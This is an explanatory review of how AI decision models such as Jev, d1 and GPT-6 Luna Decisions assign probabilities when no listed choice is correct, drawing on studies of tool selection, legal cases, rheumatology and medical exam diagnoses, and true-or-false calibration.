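A decision model returns probabilities instead of text. A developer sends it material, such as a customer's message, with an instruction and a list of named choices, and the model picks one choice and gives a probability for each. The start-up TypeSafe AI released a decision model called Jev in September 2026, and Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions followed within weeks. When these models receive a list with no correct choice, they usually still give one of the choices a high probability. If the list includes "none of the above", they nearly always choose it when the other choices are irrelevant, but they seldom choose it in legal cases where every choice looks relevant.

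### Why the probabilities sum to 1

In a typical example from Thoughtworks' *Evaluating decision models for document categorization*, the author asked Laya, a downloadable decision model, whether a document was about law, medicine, finance or technology. Laya returned 0.826 for law, 0.122 for finance, 0.032 for technology and 0.021 for medicine, which sum to 1 apart from rounding. A soup recipe would also receive four probabilities that sum to 1, even though it belongs to none of these subjects.

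Decision models usually produce such probabilities by scoring each choice and converting the scores into shares of a total, using the same formula that turns a language model's scores into token probabilities. TypeSafe has not published Jev's design. In *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, Hume (2026) tried to infer it from 10,000 calls to the model, and described the probabilities as read directly from the internal representations of a pretrained language model.

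If a decision model does use this formula, only the differences between scores matter. Suppose that two unsuitable tools have scores of −5 and −7. The first receives

$$\frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5}+e^{-7}}=0.88,$$

just as it would with scores of 5 and 3. If the developer adds "none of the above" and the model scores it at 0, the phrase receives 0.99 and the first tool falls to less than 0.01. The model's assessment of the tool is the same in both cases.

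Developers are therefore responsible for including a catch-all option. *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) reports that OpenAI advises them to add a fallback choice such as "other". In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) claims that Jev "can't hallucinate" because developers define its possible outputs in advance. This prevents Jev from inventing an answer, but the listed answer it chooses can be just as wrong.

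TypeSafe aims to train Jev to be well calibrated, as AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) explains. Decision models can be close to well calibrated when the right answer is on the list. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave 979 answers a probability of at least 0.9. These probabilities averaged 0.99, and 97% of the answers were right. For the 82 answers with probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9, the average was 0.85 and 77% were right. A developer relying on these figures would need to know whether they hold for lists that lack the right answer.

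### Tools, passages and human rights articles

The best evidence on this comes from *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, an October 2026 preprint by Rushab Munot, an independent researcher. Munot tested Jev, d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions (Luna) mainly on lists with several correct choices, but an appendix covers lists with none.

He used three datasets. In MetaTool, the model is given a user's request and must pick the software tools needed to fulfil it. In HotpotQA, it is given a question and must pick the passages that support the answer, usually two out of ten. In ECtHR, it is given the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and must pick which of ten listed articles of the human rights convention were violated.

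Munot made lists without a correct choice using either random choices from elsewhere in the same dataset or only the example's own distractors. One HotpotQA question is whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, and the two correct passages give their dates of birth. The other eight passages are distractors about tennis tournaments, and seven of them mention Rubin. A list of only these eight has plenty of text about Rubin but nothing that answers the question. The legal lists came from 153 cases with no violated article.

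He sent the model lists of both kinds without "none of the above" and recorded its confidence, meaning the highest probability it gave to any choice. He also sent most kinds of list with "none of the above" added as the only correct choice. The table gives both results.

| Choices on the list | Mean confidence without the phrase: Jev | d1 | Luna | "None of the above" chosen when offered: Jev | d1 | Luna |
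|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tools | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Random passages | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Own distractors, tools | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | – | – | – |
| Own distractors, passages | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Own distractors, legal articles | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 37% | 7% | 17% |

When Jev had to choose from a list of random, unsuitable tools, it gave one of them an average probability of 0.78, but it chose "none of the above" on 95% of such lists when that option was available. A forced choice can therefore hide that the model would reject every tool listed. Confidence is also a poor guide to how badly the choices fit, because random tools received almost the same figures as the more plausible tools that came with the request.

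In the legal cases, the models' expected calibration error was only 1 to 3 percentage points when exactly one article was violated. When no article was violated, their mean confidence was 0.83 to 0.87 although every answer was wrong, so the error was 83 to 87 points. Testing the models only on cases with a violation would not have revealed this overconfidence.

Developers can also set a confidence threshold and treat any answer below it as uncertain. Thoughtworks did this with Laya, and some cooking recipes and a poem correctly fell below the threshold. But this was a small trial with one model, and a threshold works only if confidence drops when nothing fits. Mean confidence was above 0.8 on the legal cases without a violation, so even a fairly strict threshold would accept many wrong answers.

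Luna can also refuse a question and return no probabilities. It refused 46% of the lists of random choices, compared with about 4% of the ordinary lists, while Jev and d1 refused none. Munot resent one of Luna's refused requests with various changes. Luna answered when he added "none of the above" or a suitable passage, or changed the question to one that a listed passage fitted. In this case, at least, Luna seems to have refused because nothing on the list fitted. If adding "none of the above" always prevented a refusal, Luna refused two-thirds of the random lists without it. Luna's mean confidence in the table covers only the lists it answered, so the figure probably understates how often Luna detected that no choice was correct.

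### How plausible the distractors are

The models seem to be worse at recognising that no choice fits when the wrong choices are more plausible. The cleanest comparison is within HotpotQA, where the task stays the same. All three models chose "none of the above" on every list of random passages, but on only 79% to 88% of the lists made from a question's own distractors. Passages about Rubin's tournaments are harder to reject than passages about unrelated topics, though neither kind gives her age.

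Models may be even more likely to choose a legal article when none is correct. People bring a case to the Court because they believe that a state has violated their rights, so the facts nearly always resemble what some article forbids. To choose "none of the above", a model has to discount that resemblance. Tam and colleagues found that ordinary language models lost more accuracy in business ethics than in mathematics, which fits the same pattern.

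However, the fall from 79–88% on passages to 7–37% on legal cases is weaker evidence for this explanation than the comparison within HotpotQA, because both the task and the distractors changed. Munot had no random lists for the legal cases, presumably because the dataset uses the same ten articles throughout. He also did not add "none of the above" to the lists of plausible tools, which would have allowed a second comparison within one dataset.

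Some of Munot's other results count against the explanation that the legal task is simply harder. On lists with several correct choices, the models ranked every correct choice above every distractor in 73% to 79% of legal cases, compared with 70% to 85% for passages and 52% to 73% for tools. When he chose the best single threshold for each model and dataset, the models identified exactly the right set of articles in 48% to 54% of cases, which is similar to their results on tools (34% to 57%) and slightly worse than on passages (49% to 64%). On lists with one correct choice, they were better calibrated on legal articles than on tools, where the error was 8 to 14 points. HotpotQA, whose questions need two passages, is also not obviously easy for Jev. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* reports that TypeSafe itself lists questions requiring several steps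 among the model's weaknesses.

But all of these legal results come from cases with at least one violation. They show that the models can tell which article was violated. A model could be good at this without being able to tell whether the Court found any violation. The second task may be much harder, especially if the facts alone do not settle the outcome.

In this dataset, 847 of the 1,000 test cases also have at least one violation, so a model with no other information should give "none of the above" a probability of about 0.15. The facts of a case would have to be at least 5.5 times as probable without a violation as with one to make "none of the above" more likely than not. A well-calibrated model might rarely find evidence that strong, so it would seldom choose the phrase even while giving it a reasonable probability. Munot does not report that probability.

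His data might separate these explanations, because he also asked the models a yes-or-no question about each article in all 1,000 cases. However, he does not report the answers for the 153 cases without a violation separately. If the models rejected each article when asked about it alone but still chose one from the list, the list format would explain the error. If they accepted an article in both formats, they had probably misjudged the case.

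### How often the phrase is chosen wrongly

Jev chose "none of the above" in 37% of the legal cases and d1 in 7%. Jev may be better at detecting that no article was violated, or it may just choose the phrase more readily. Munot does not report how often the models chose it on comparable lists that did contain a correct choice, so these figures don't show which explanation is right. The legal figures also come from only 153 cases, each tested with the choices in a single order.

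In another of his tests, the models got 2,795 requests for which one listed tool was correct and the last choice was "None". When the correct tool was first in the list, Jev was right 78% of the time, d1 69% and Luna 80%. When it was tenth, the figures were 80%, 74% and 67%. Jev therefore chose "None" wrongly on at most 22% of these lists, d1 on at most 31% and Luna on at most 33%. If half of all lists lacked the correct tool, and the models rejected incomplete lists as often as they rejected random tools, the correct tool would be missing at least 74% of the time when any of the three chose "None". This estimate is rough, because the two tests used different wrong tools and random tools are easy to reject. Still, it makes it unlikely that the models rejected random tools so often only because they tend to choose "None".

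### Removing the top choice

The probabilities on a list might be shares of a fixed underlying distribution, in which each choice has a certain strength that does not depend on what else is listed. If so, removing one choice should leave the ratios between the others unchanged. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the choice that is removed and $p_2$ that of another choice. The new probability of the second choice should be

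$$p_2'=\frac{p_2}{1-p_1}.$$

If the first choice had 0.75 and the second 0.20, for example, the second should rise to 0.80.

Munot tested this on lists with at least two correct choices. He removed the correct choice with the highest probability and sent the list again. The probability of the second correct choice rose steeply. For Jev, it rose from an average of 0.11 to 0.71 on tools. The table compares the average predicted by the formula with the average he observed. It leaves out lists where the remaining choices had a total probability below 0.1 before the removal, because small rounding errors would greatly affect the prediction.

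| Model | Tools, predicted and observed | Passages, predicted and observed | Legal articles, predicted and observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.77, 0.72 | 0.80, 0.67 | 0.72, 0.71 |
| d1 | 0.64, 0.61 | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.67 |
| Luna | 0.40, 0.49 | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.59, 0.68 |

The predictions are off by between 0.01 and 0.13, so the probabilities behave roughly like fixed shares. The errors could be larger on individual lists, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If Hume is right that Jev lets the options influence each other before it chooses, its probabilities should depart somewhat from fixed shares. The largest errors, for Jev and d1 on passages, may occur because many HotpotQA questions need both passages, so removing one makes the other less useful.

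Like any forced choice, this test can't measure residual credence, because the formula can hold whatever the size of the residual. The students who saw a pruned fault tree could assign the probability of the missing branches to a catch-all, but Munot's lists had no such option. Repeating the test with "none of the above" on the list, and removing every correct choice, would show whether their probability moves to that option.

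### Five copies of the same choice

Fixed shares would also require identical choices to receive identical probabilities, but the models gave them different ones. Munot gave the models lists of five copies of one correct choice, which differed only in a random label, so each copy should have received 0.20. He sent every list in five orders so that each copy appeared once in every position.

For d1, the average gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored copies was 77 percentage points on tools, 69 on passages and 37 on legal articles. Luna's gaps were 79, 75 and 51 points. Both models usually picked the first copy, d1 in at least 97% of its answers and Luna in 76% to 98%. On one list of five copies of a passage about the actress Shirley Temple, Luna gave the first copy 0.82 and none of the others more than 0.09. Jev's gaps were much smaller, at 17 to 26 points. It favored the first copy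 on passages and the last on legal articles.

Position has much less influence when one choice is clearly better than the rest. Moving the single correct tool from first to tenth place raised Jev's accuracy by 2 points and d1's by 4, though it lowered Luna's by 13.

A list with no correct choice can be such a case, since all its choices may be about equally bad. Position alone could therefore produce much of d1's and Luna's high confidence on these lists, but it can't explain Jev's. Jev's gap on tools was 18 points, so its highest copy can have averaged no more than 0.34, far below the 0.78 it gave to its top choice among random tools. Jev must have rated some of the unsuitable tools clearly better than others, and rescaling turned that difference into high confidence.

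### Whether the results apply to other models

Munot studied three models through their makers' online services. Liquid AI and OpenAI do not publish version numbers for theirs, so his results describe the models available in October 2026. In November, Liquid AI announced a successor to d1 that can read a value from a document, such as the amount due on an invoice, and answers "not found" if the value is missing (*d1.2*, 2026). This built-in way to reject the question applies to a new type of task, not to choosing from a list.

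He did not test models that generate text, which may behave differently from decision models of the same name. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) used GPT-6 Luna in both forms to imitate people answering a survey. Luna agreed with statements more than the human respondents did in both forms, by 1.48 of the humans' standard deviations as a decision model and by 0.53 when it wrote its answers as text. The prompts and settings also differed, and the researchers could not confirm that both services ran the same underlying model. Still, Luna's 17% on the legal cases is a poor guide to how its text-generating version would answer them.

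It would be easy to compare decision models directly with ordinary language models. *General Decision Models* (2026) includes a prompt that makes ordinary models answer in the same format, with a probability for every listed option, even if it is zero. Researchers could use this prompt to test ordinary models on the same legal cases, both with and without a violation, and record the probability they assign to "none of the above" in each case.

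## Diagnosis when the right disease is not on the list

A doctor's list of possible diagnoses can leave out the disease the patient has. A language model asked to choose from such a list should reject it. In a test on difficult rheumatology cases, the most accurate model chose a listed disease every time, even when "none of the above" was available and correct. Models reject incomplete lists more often in larger medical tests, where many of the remaining choices are less plausible.

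### How the rheumatology lists came to be incomplete

*Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) uses 70 patient descriptions from an existing test called RheumBench. Sixty come from published reports of rare rheumatic diseases and conditions that resemble them, and ten come from a hospital in Hamburg. Each has a reference diagnosis that two rheumatologists had checked for plausibility.

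In the original test, language models proposed diagnoses in their own words. Madrid-García and colleagues turned these proposals into an alphabetical list of 5 to 18 candidates for each patient. The list included the reference diagnosis in 52 cases and lacked it in the other 18, where none of the earlier models had proposed it.

These lists are therefore incomplete for a realistic reason, unlike exam questions from which an experimenter has deleted the right answer. But the 18 cases are probably among the hardest, so a model that fails to reject a list may do so because it lacks medical knowledge.

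The study compared nine model conditions. Five were decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text: Jev, GPT-6 Luna, Cloudflare's Clef, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Laya. The other four used ordinary language models, which wrote out a probability for each option: OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with and without reasoning, and two small models run on a laptop, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B. Every model had to pick the most likely diagnosis from the options.

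The table gives the number of cases. The first three columns of figures come from lists without "none of the above", and the last two from lists with it.

| Condition | Right diagnosis chosen (of 52) | Probability of 0.90 or more, right diagnosis listed (of 52) | Probability of 0.90 or more, right diagnosis missing (of 18) | "None of the above" chosen correctly (of 18) | "None of the above" chosen wrongly (of 52) |
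|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning | 40 | 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | 39 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 | 22 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Clef | 31 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jev | 26 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 21 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Laya | 5 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 32 |

### Confidence in answers that had to be wrong

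A clinic might accept a model's answer when its probability is at least 0.90 and send the other cases to a doctor. Without "none of the above", every answer to the 18 incomplete lists was wrong, yet this rule would have accepted at least one answer in six of the nine conditions. It would have accepted seven answers from Laya and one from each of the other five.

Excluding Laya, the rule would have stopped 139 of 144 wrong answers. GPT-6 Sol with reasoning reached 0.90 in 44% of the cases where the right diagnosis was listed and in 6% of those where it was missing. For Luna the figures were 42% and 6%. Their confidence may have been lower because the cases were harder, rather than because the right disease was missing. When Luna chose a wrong disease from a list that included the right one, it reached 0.90 in 1 of 19 cases, compared with 1 of 18 when the right disease was missing. For Jev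 the figures were 2 of 26 and 1 of 18. These samples are small, but they suggest that both models were about as confident when they chose wrongly from a complete list as when the right diagnosis was missing. Their lower confidence is a sign of doubt about the chosen disease, but not specifically about whether the list is complete.

### Adding "none of the above"

The researchers then added "none of the above" as the last choice on all 70 lists. In six of the nine conditions, the model did not choose it in any of the 18 cases where it was correct.

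Laya chose the phrase correctly nine times, more often than any other model. But it also chose the phrase for 32 of the 52 complete lists, so it did so 50% of the time when the phrase was correct and 62% of the time when it was wrong. Of its 41 choices of the phrase, 22% were correct, compared with the 26% expected if it had picked cases at random. Its correct choices therefore don't show that it recognised when a disease was missing. When the phrase was not on the list, Laya still named the right diagnosis no more often than random guessing would.

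Luna's four hits are better evidence, because it never chose the phrase when the list was complete. If it had picked four of the 70 cases at random, all four would have had incomplete lists only about 0.3% of the time. Difficulty alone does not explain this well either, because Luna also got 20 of the cases with complete lists wrong without choosing the phrase in any of them. Still, it missed 14 of the 18 incomplete lists. Microsoft-Decision-1's three hits and two false alarms are weaker evidence, since five random picks would include at least three incomplete lists about 10% of the time.

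Jev never chose the phrase here, although it chose it more than twice as often as Luna in Munot's legal cases. How often a model rejects one kind of list evidently doesn't predict well how often it will reject another.

### What GPT-6 Sol's zero can support

GPT-6 Sol with reasoning did not choose "none of the above" in any of the 70 cases, but it got 43 of the 52 complete cases right when the phrase was on the list and 40 when it wasn't. The gain came entirely from choosing better among the listed diseases. The phrase might have made Sol check the candidates more carefully, but the evidence for this is weak. Across three runs of identical requests, Sol changed its answer in 6 of the 52 cases, although it got 40 right each time. Other scores also changed slightly when the phrase was added: Sol without reasoning gained two correct answers, Gemma lost two, and Jev, Luna and Clef lost one each.

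Eighteen cases are too few to show that Sol never rejects an incomplete list. For zero successes in $n$ cases, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an uncertain proportion, is

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}=\frac{1.96^2}{18+1.96^2}=0.176.$$

Sol's true rate on cases like these could therefore be as high as about 18%. A model that chose the phrase on a tenth of incomplete lists would still score zero out of 18 about 15% of the time. Sol may therefore sometimes reject such lists, though the result rules out that it usually does. The result also does not establish that Sol is worse at this than Luna, because if four correct choices of the phrase fell at random among the two models' 36 answers, all four would belong to the same model about 10% of the time.

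Sol may also have given "none of the above" a substantial probability without ever choosing it. It had to state that probability in every case, but Madrid-García and colleagues report only how often it chose that option. Because "none of the above" is not itself a diagnosis, a model asked for the most likely diagnosis might name the best candidate on the list even if it thought the list was probably incomplete. The researchers offer the saved responses on request, so someone could compare the probabilities Sol gave that option on complete and incomplete lists.

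### Diagnoses that were nearly right

A candidate counted as correct only if it named the reference diagnosis, but some of the others may have been close enough to be defensible. The researchers describe many of the candidates as close alternatives. In 12 cases they had to match a candidate to the reference diagnosis by hand because the wording differed.

Suppose the reference diagnosis is granulomatosis with polyangiitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, and the list omits it but includes "ANCA-associated vasculitis", the group of diseases to which it belongs. The broader diagnosis would be true, so "none of the above" would be wrong. Madrid-García and colleagues do not describe the 18 cases individually, so it is unclear whether any are like this. Sol's one confident answer to an incomplete list could be a broader diagnosis of this kind.

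A clinician who checked altered exam questions for Bedi and colleagues found about a third unsuitable. If a third of the 18 lists were also unsuitable because they contained an acceptable diagnosis, 12 cases would remain, and the upper limit on Sol's rate would rise from 18% to 24%. Rheumatologists who had not seen the models' answers could settle this by checking each list for an acceptable diagnosis.

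### Larger tests with easier alternatives

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, tested 23 models on a much larger set of questions. They replaced the right answer to each of 2,382 questions with "none of the above" in the same position. Two of the four question sets came from exams and two from hospital records. In one of the hospital sets, the model had to use a patient's history and test results to choose among four abdominal diseases, including appendicitis and pancreatitis. All models, including the ordinary language models, had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

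The table shows results for some of them as percentages. D3-27B, Kev-4B and GLiNER2.5-Decide are decision models, and Baichuan-M3 and MedGemma are language models specialised in medicine.

| Model | Correct on original questions | "None of the above" chosen after replacement | The same, on questions first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 70.1 |
| D3-27B | 82.5 | 67.0 | 70.1 |
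| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.9 | 69.0 | 73.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.3 | 65.9 | 70.5 |
| Baichuan-M3-235B | 72.1 | 51.1 | 54.8 |
| MedGemma 4B | 59.3 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Kev-4B | 67.0 | 77.4 | 86.7 |
| GLiNER2.5-Decide | 24.6 | 40.4 | 87.5 |

Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models. The last column is the most informative because it covers only questions for which the model had found the right answer. Even on those questions, Jev chose a wrong answer about 30% of the time.

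The same version of Jev had not rejected any of the 18 incomplete rheumatology lists. One likely reason is that many of the alternatives in the larger test were far-fetched. For one patient with severe pneumonia, the other three choices were epilepsy, a fractured skull or face, and a broken lower leg. In the rheumatology test, every alternative was a disease that an earlier model had proposed for that patient. Jev was also less accurate on the rheumatology cases, choosing the right disease from only half of the complete lists.

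Only Kev-4B and GLiNER2.5-Decide became more accurate. "None of the above" was correct in every altered question, so Du and colleagues could not count false alarms, and the higher accuracy does not show that these models were good at noticing missing answers. GLiNER2.5-Decide was close to guessing on the original questions. Across the full set of medical tasks, it changed 72% of its answers when the options were reordered, so it seems to choose largely by position. A model that always chose the first option would pick "none of the above" on every question it had previously got right, because the phrase took the right answer's place. That could explain most of GLiNER2.5-Decide's 87.5%. Kev-4B changed only 13%, so position explains less of its score.

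In a second experiment, Du and colleagues kept the right answer on the list and added the option "ABSTAIN" to 2,501 questions. Kev-4B chose it 24% of the time and Jev 4.5%. Kev-4B's high rate suggests that part of its success with "none of the above" came from a general readiness to decline, although abstaining is not the same as rejecting the list. Kev-4B did tend to abstain on harder questions. It had originally answered 63.8% of all the questions correctly, and 68.9% of the ones it still answered when it could abstain. For Jev the difference was 0.6 percentage points.

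### More alternatives and other ways to decline

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran the replacement test on 17 language models, using two sets of exam questions and a set of complex real cases from a medical journal. On the real cases, with three wrong options, GPT-4o chose "none of the above" about 30% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 50%.

They also varied the number of wrong options from one to three. On the real cases, as the list grew, the models' rate of choosing "none of the above" fell almost twice as fast as their accuracy on complete lists. For GPT-5.2 it fell three to four times as fast. Each extra wrong option is another chance for a wrong answer to look right, and an incomplete list has no right answer to choose instead. This may partly explain why models so rarely rejected the rheumatology lists, which had five to 18 candidates.

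GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" on about 50% of the real cases. When "I don't know" replaced that option, the rate fell to 25%, and with "I need assistance" it fell to 20%. Guo and colleagues treat the three phrases as equivalent, but a model that is sure the right answer is missing has a reason to choose "none of the above" and less reason to say that it doesn't know. The lower rates are therefore weak evidence about residual credence.

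Other recent clinical tests withhold information about the patient instead of the right diagnosis. They measure abstention, and count both unsupported answers and unnecessary abstentions as errors. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), most models gave a diagnosis in over 60% of the psychiatric cases that experts thought lacked enough information for one. Models that did this less often tended to withhold more diagnoses that the information supported. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), annotators thought a clinician should decline to answer 38 of 49 altered medical questions. The model declined 5 of those 38 (13%) and 2 of the other 11 (18%). It was therefore right in 71% of the cases it declined, while declining at random would have been right 78% of the time.

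## A hidden "uncertain" share behind true-or-false probabilities

The tests of incomplete lists looked for residual credence in an explicit option, usually "none of the above". Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, instead looked for hidden doubt in questions whose only options are "True" and "False". He found that the decision model Jev gives different probabilities for the same proposition depending on the type of question, and he argues that the true-or-false format hides a third share, for "uncertain". The mismatch has other possible explanations, and even if the third share exists, it is not credence in an unlisted answer.

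### Problems with an exact probability

Porcedda's dataset, Sys1Cal-v1, has 92 problems about propositions whose exact probability is fixed in advance. Some problems state the probability. In others, Jev has to calculate it using counts, combined events, conditional probabilities or one or more applications of Bayes' rule. Porcedda wrote each problem in about four equivalent forms, making 365 versions in total. In one problem, there are 800 objects called zors and 200 called nifs, and the proposition is that an object drawn at random is a zor. The right probability is 0.8, and it stays the same if the counts are 80,000 and 20,000 or appear in a table.

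Porcedda put each proposition to Jev in all three of its question types, which TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* defines. A Noul question is whether a statement is true, and the answer is one number between 0 and 1. A Choice answer divides the probability among listed options, here "False" and "True". A Score answer divides it among ordered levels, and Porcedda used ten, from "Completely false" to "Completely true". To get one number from a Score answer, he gave the levels evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and took their probability-weighted average, $\mu$.

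He asked every question ten times, averaged the answers, and measured accuracy as 1 minus the distance from the right probability. For example, an answer of 0.7 scores 0.9 when the right probability is 0.8. The table also shows how much the answers differed between equivalent versions of a problem. SemIf is an open-source model that answers only Choice questions.

| Model and question type | Mean accuracy | Mean difference between equivalent versions |
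|---|---|---|
| Jev, Noul | 0.918 | 0.044 |
| Jev, Score | 0.886 | 0.066 |
| Jev, Choice | 0.764 | 0.100 |
| SemIf, Choice | 0.629 | 0.117 |

Jev's Choice answers are not much more accurate than always answering 0.5, which would give a mean accuracy of 0.75 if the right probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The errors follow a pattern. When the right probability was 0.5 or more, Choice tended to give "True" a very high probability. When it was below 0.5, the answers were more scattered.

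### How a missing share could explain the mismatch

Porcedda supposes that Jev divides its probability into three shares, $T$ for true, $U$ for uncertain and $F$ for false:

$$T+U+F=1.$$

A Choice question with two options has no place for $U$. If Jev drops it and rescales the other two shares to sum to 1, the reported probability is

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{T}{T+F}=\frac{T}{1-U}.$$

As with residual credence in a forced choice, many combinations of $T$ and $U$ would give the same report. Porcedda therefore needs two more assumptions. He sets $T$ equal to the Score average $\mu$, because Score answers were close to the right probabilities. He also assumes that the uncertain share has the form

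$$U=\mu^{\alpha}(1-\mu)^{\beta},$$

with $\alpha$ above 0 and $\beta$ at least 1. This makes $U$ zero when $\mu$ is 0 or 1, and it keeps $F$ from becoming negative. The predicted Choice probability is then

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{\mu}{1-\mu^{\alpha}(1-\mu)^{\beta}}.$$

The best fit has $\alpha=0.530$ and $\beta=1.011$ and explains 83.4% of the variance in the Choice probabilities. Including $U$ brings the predictions an average of 0.110 closer to Jev's Choice answers.

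To test whether $U$ could be zero, Porcedda multiplied it by a scale factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The best single value was 0.978, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.789 to 1. Separate estimates for the 92 problems averaged 0.821, and the probability of such a result if $\lambda$ were zero is about $3\times10^{-44}$. But the formula reduces to $P(\text{True})=\mu$ when $\lambda$ is zero, so the test shows only that Choice probabilities are systematically higher than Score averages. Anything other than $U$ that raised the Choice probabilities would also have produced a tiny p-value.

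### A decision that changes twice

Porcedda gives an example in which the missing share affects what a program should do. The program must act as if a proposition is true, act as if it is false, or defer to a person. The penalty is 100 for a wrong action, 45 for deferring and 0 for a right action.

Jev's Choice answer gives the proposition a probability of 0.632. On the fitted curve, this corresponds to $T=0.400$, $U=0.367$ and $F=0.233$, since $0.400/(0.400+0.233)=0.632$. The program can use the reported probability, the corrected value of 0.400, or the range from $T$ to $T+U$, which allows for any part of the uncertain share being true. The table shows each action's expected cost under the two probabilities and its worst-case cost over the range.

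| Probability used | Act as if true | Act as if false | Defer | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.632, as reported | 36.8 | 63.2 | 45 | Act as if true |
| 0.400, corrected | 60.0 | 40.0 | 45 | Act as if false |
| 0.400 to 0.767, worst case | 60.0 | 76.7 | 45 | Defer |

The change from acting as if the proposition is true to acting as if it is false comes entirely from the corrected probability. The change to deferring also depends on Porcedda's switch from expected costs to worst-case costs, which is a more cautious rule. If 0.400 is the right probability, deferring costs 5 more on average than acting as if the proposition is false. Porcedda set $T$ equal to the Score average because that average was close to the right probability, which is also a reason to rely on 0.400 and ignore the rest of the range.

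### Two different accuracy figures

According to the paper's abstract, recovering $U$ raises the median accuracy of Choice answers from 0.771 to 0.978, but these two figures measure different things. When Porcedda corrected each Choice probability with the fitted curve, as in the change from 0.632 to 0.400, the median rose from 0.771 to 0.903 and the mean from 0.764 to 0.880.

This is a large improvement, although he fitted the curve and tested the correction on the same dataset. The corrected answers are still less accurate on average than Jev's Noul answers, which need no correction. A developer who wants the probability of a single proposition would do better to ask a Noul question.

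The 0.978 figure (0.971 in the paper's conclusion) is the median score of the interval from $T$ to $T+U$. An interval scores 1 if it contains the right probability, and otherwise 1 minus the distance from that probability to the nearer end. An interval from 0 to 1 would always score 1.

Porcedda's intervals are 0.292 wide on average, which makes a high score much easier to get. If the right probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, giving an interval of this width centred on 0.5, whatever the problem, would score 0.875 on average, compared with 0.75 for always answering exactly 0.5. Porcedda acknowledges that wider intervals are easier to satisfy and says the width should be reported with the score.

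The comparison with raw Choice answers also makes the interval look more useful than it is. By definition, the interval begins at the Score average, so it can never be less accurate than that average. Adding the uncertain share raised mean accuracy from Score's 0.886 to 0.931, but made the answer much less precise.

### Exaggeration as a rival explanation

Jev may simply exaggerate the probability of whichever option is likelier. *General Decision Models* reports an experiment with 100 problems in which one of four labels had to be correct and Jev could calculate their probabilities from counts. Jev picked the likeliest label every time, but gave it an average probability of 89% instead of the correct 36%. Four language models that reasoned before answering were off by less than half a percentage point on average.

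A missing "uncertain" share is a poor explanation for this result. If it had reduced the probabilities of all four labels by the same proportion, rescaling would have restored the most likely label to 36%. To raise that label to 89%, the missing share would have to remove about 93% of the other three labels' probability and none of the most likely label's. A simpler explanation is that Jev gives the most likely label too high a probability.

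Exaggeration alone cannot produce Porcedda's curve, because it would push probabilities below 0.5 further down, and his curve raises them. Adding a preference for "True" solves this. Consider the rule

$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{1-P(\text{True})}=3.16\left(\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\right)^{1.45}.$$

The exponent of 1.45 raises the probability of the likelier option, and the factor of 3.16 raises the probability of "True". This rule has no uncertain share, but its predictions stay within about 0.02 of Porcedda's over the whole range. The table lists both sets of predictions for five Score averages.

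| Score average | Inferred uncertain share | P(True) with the uncertain share dropped | P(True) with exaggeration and a preference for "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The fit therefore gives almost no reason to prefer the three-share model. There is independent evidence that Jev's probabilities are exaggerated, but less evidence that they are biased toward "True". That bias could come from the word or from its position in the list, since Porcedda's example item puts "False" first and he does not report reversing the order. Position is probably not the main cause. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), Jev sorted short texts such as customers' messages, and reversing the two options changed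 its average probabilities by less than 0.01.

The inferred share also doesn't track uncertainty. A proposition with a probability of 0.1 is as uncertain as one with a probability of 0.9, but the formula gives the first an uncertain share three times as large. The share is largest when $\mu$ is about 0.34, although uncertainty between true and false is greatest at 0.5.

Negating a proposition exposes the same problem. In the worked example, the false share is 0.233, so the negation should have a true share of 0.233. But if its Score average is the expected 0.6, the formula makes its true share 0.6 instead. This happens because Porcedda leaves $T$ equal to $\mu$ and takes the whole uncertain share out of "False".

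Score and Choice also need not reflect the same hidden shares. TypeSafe AI states that Jev evaluates every question independently. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) found that Jev's yes-or-no and Choice probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09 on average. They cite the developer's caution that a Choice answer is relative to its options, while a yes-or-no answer is absolute.

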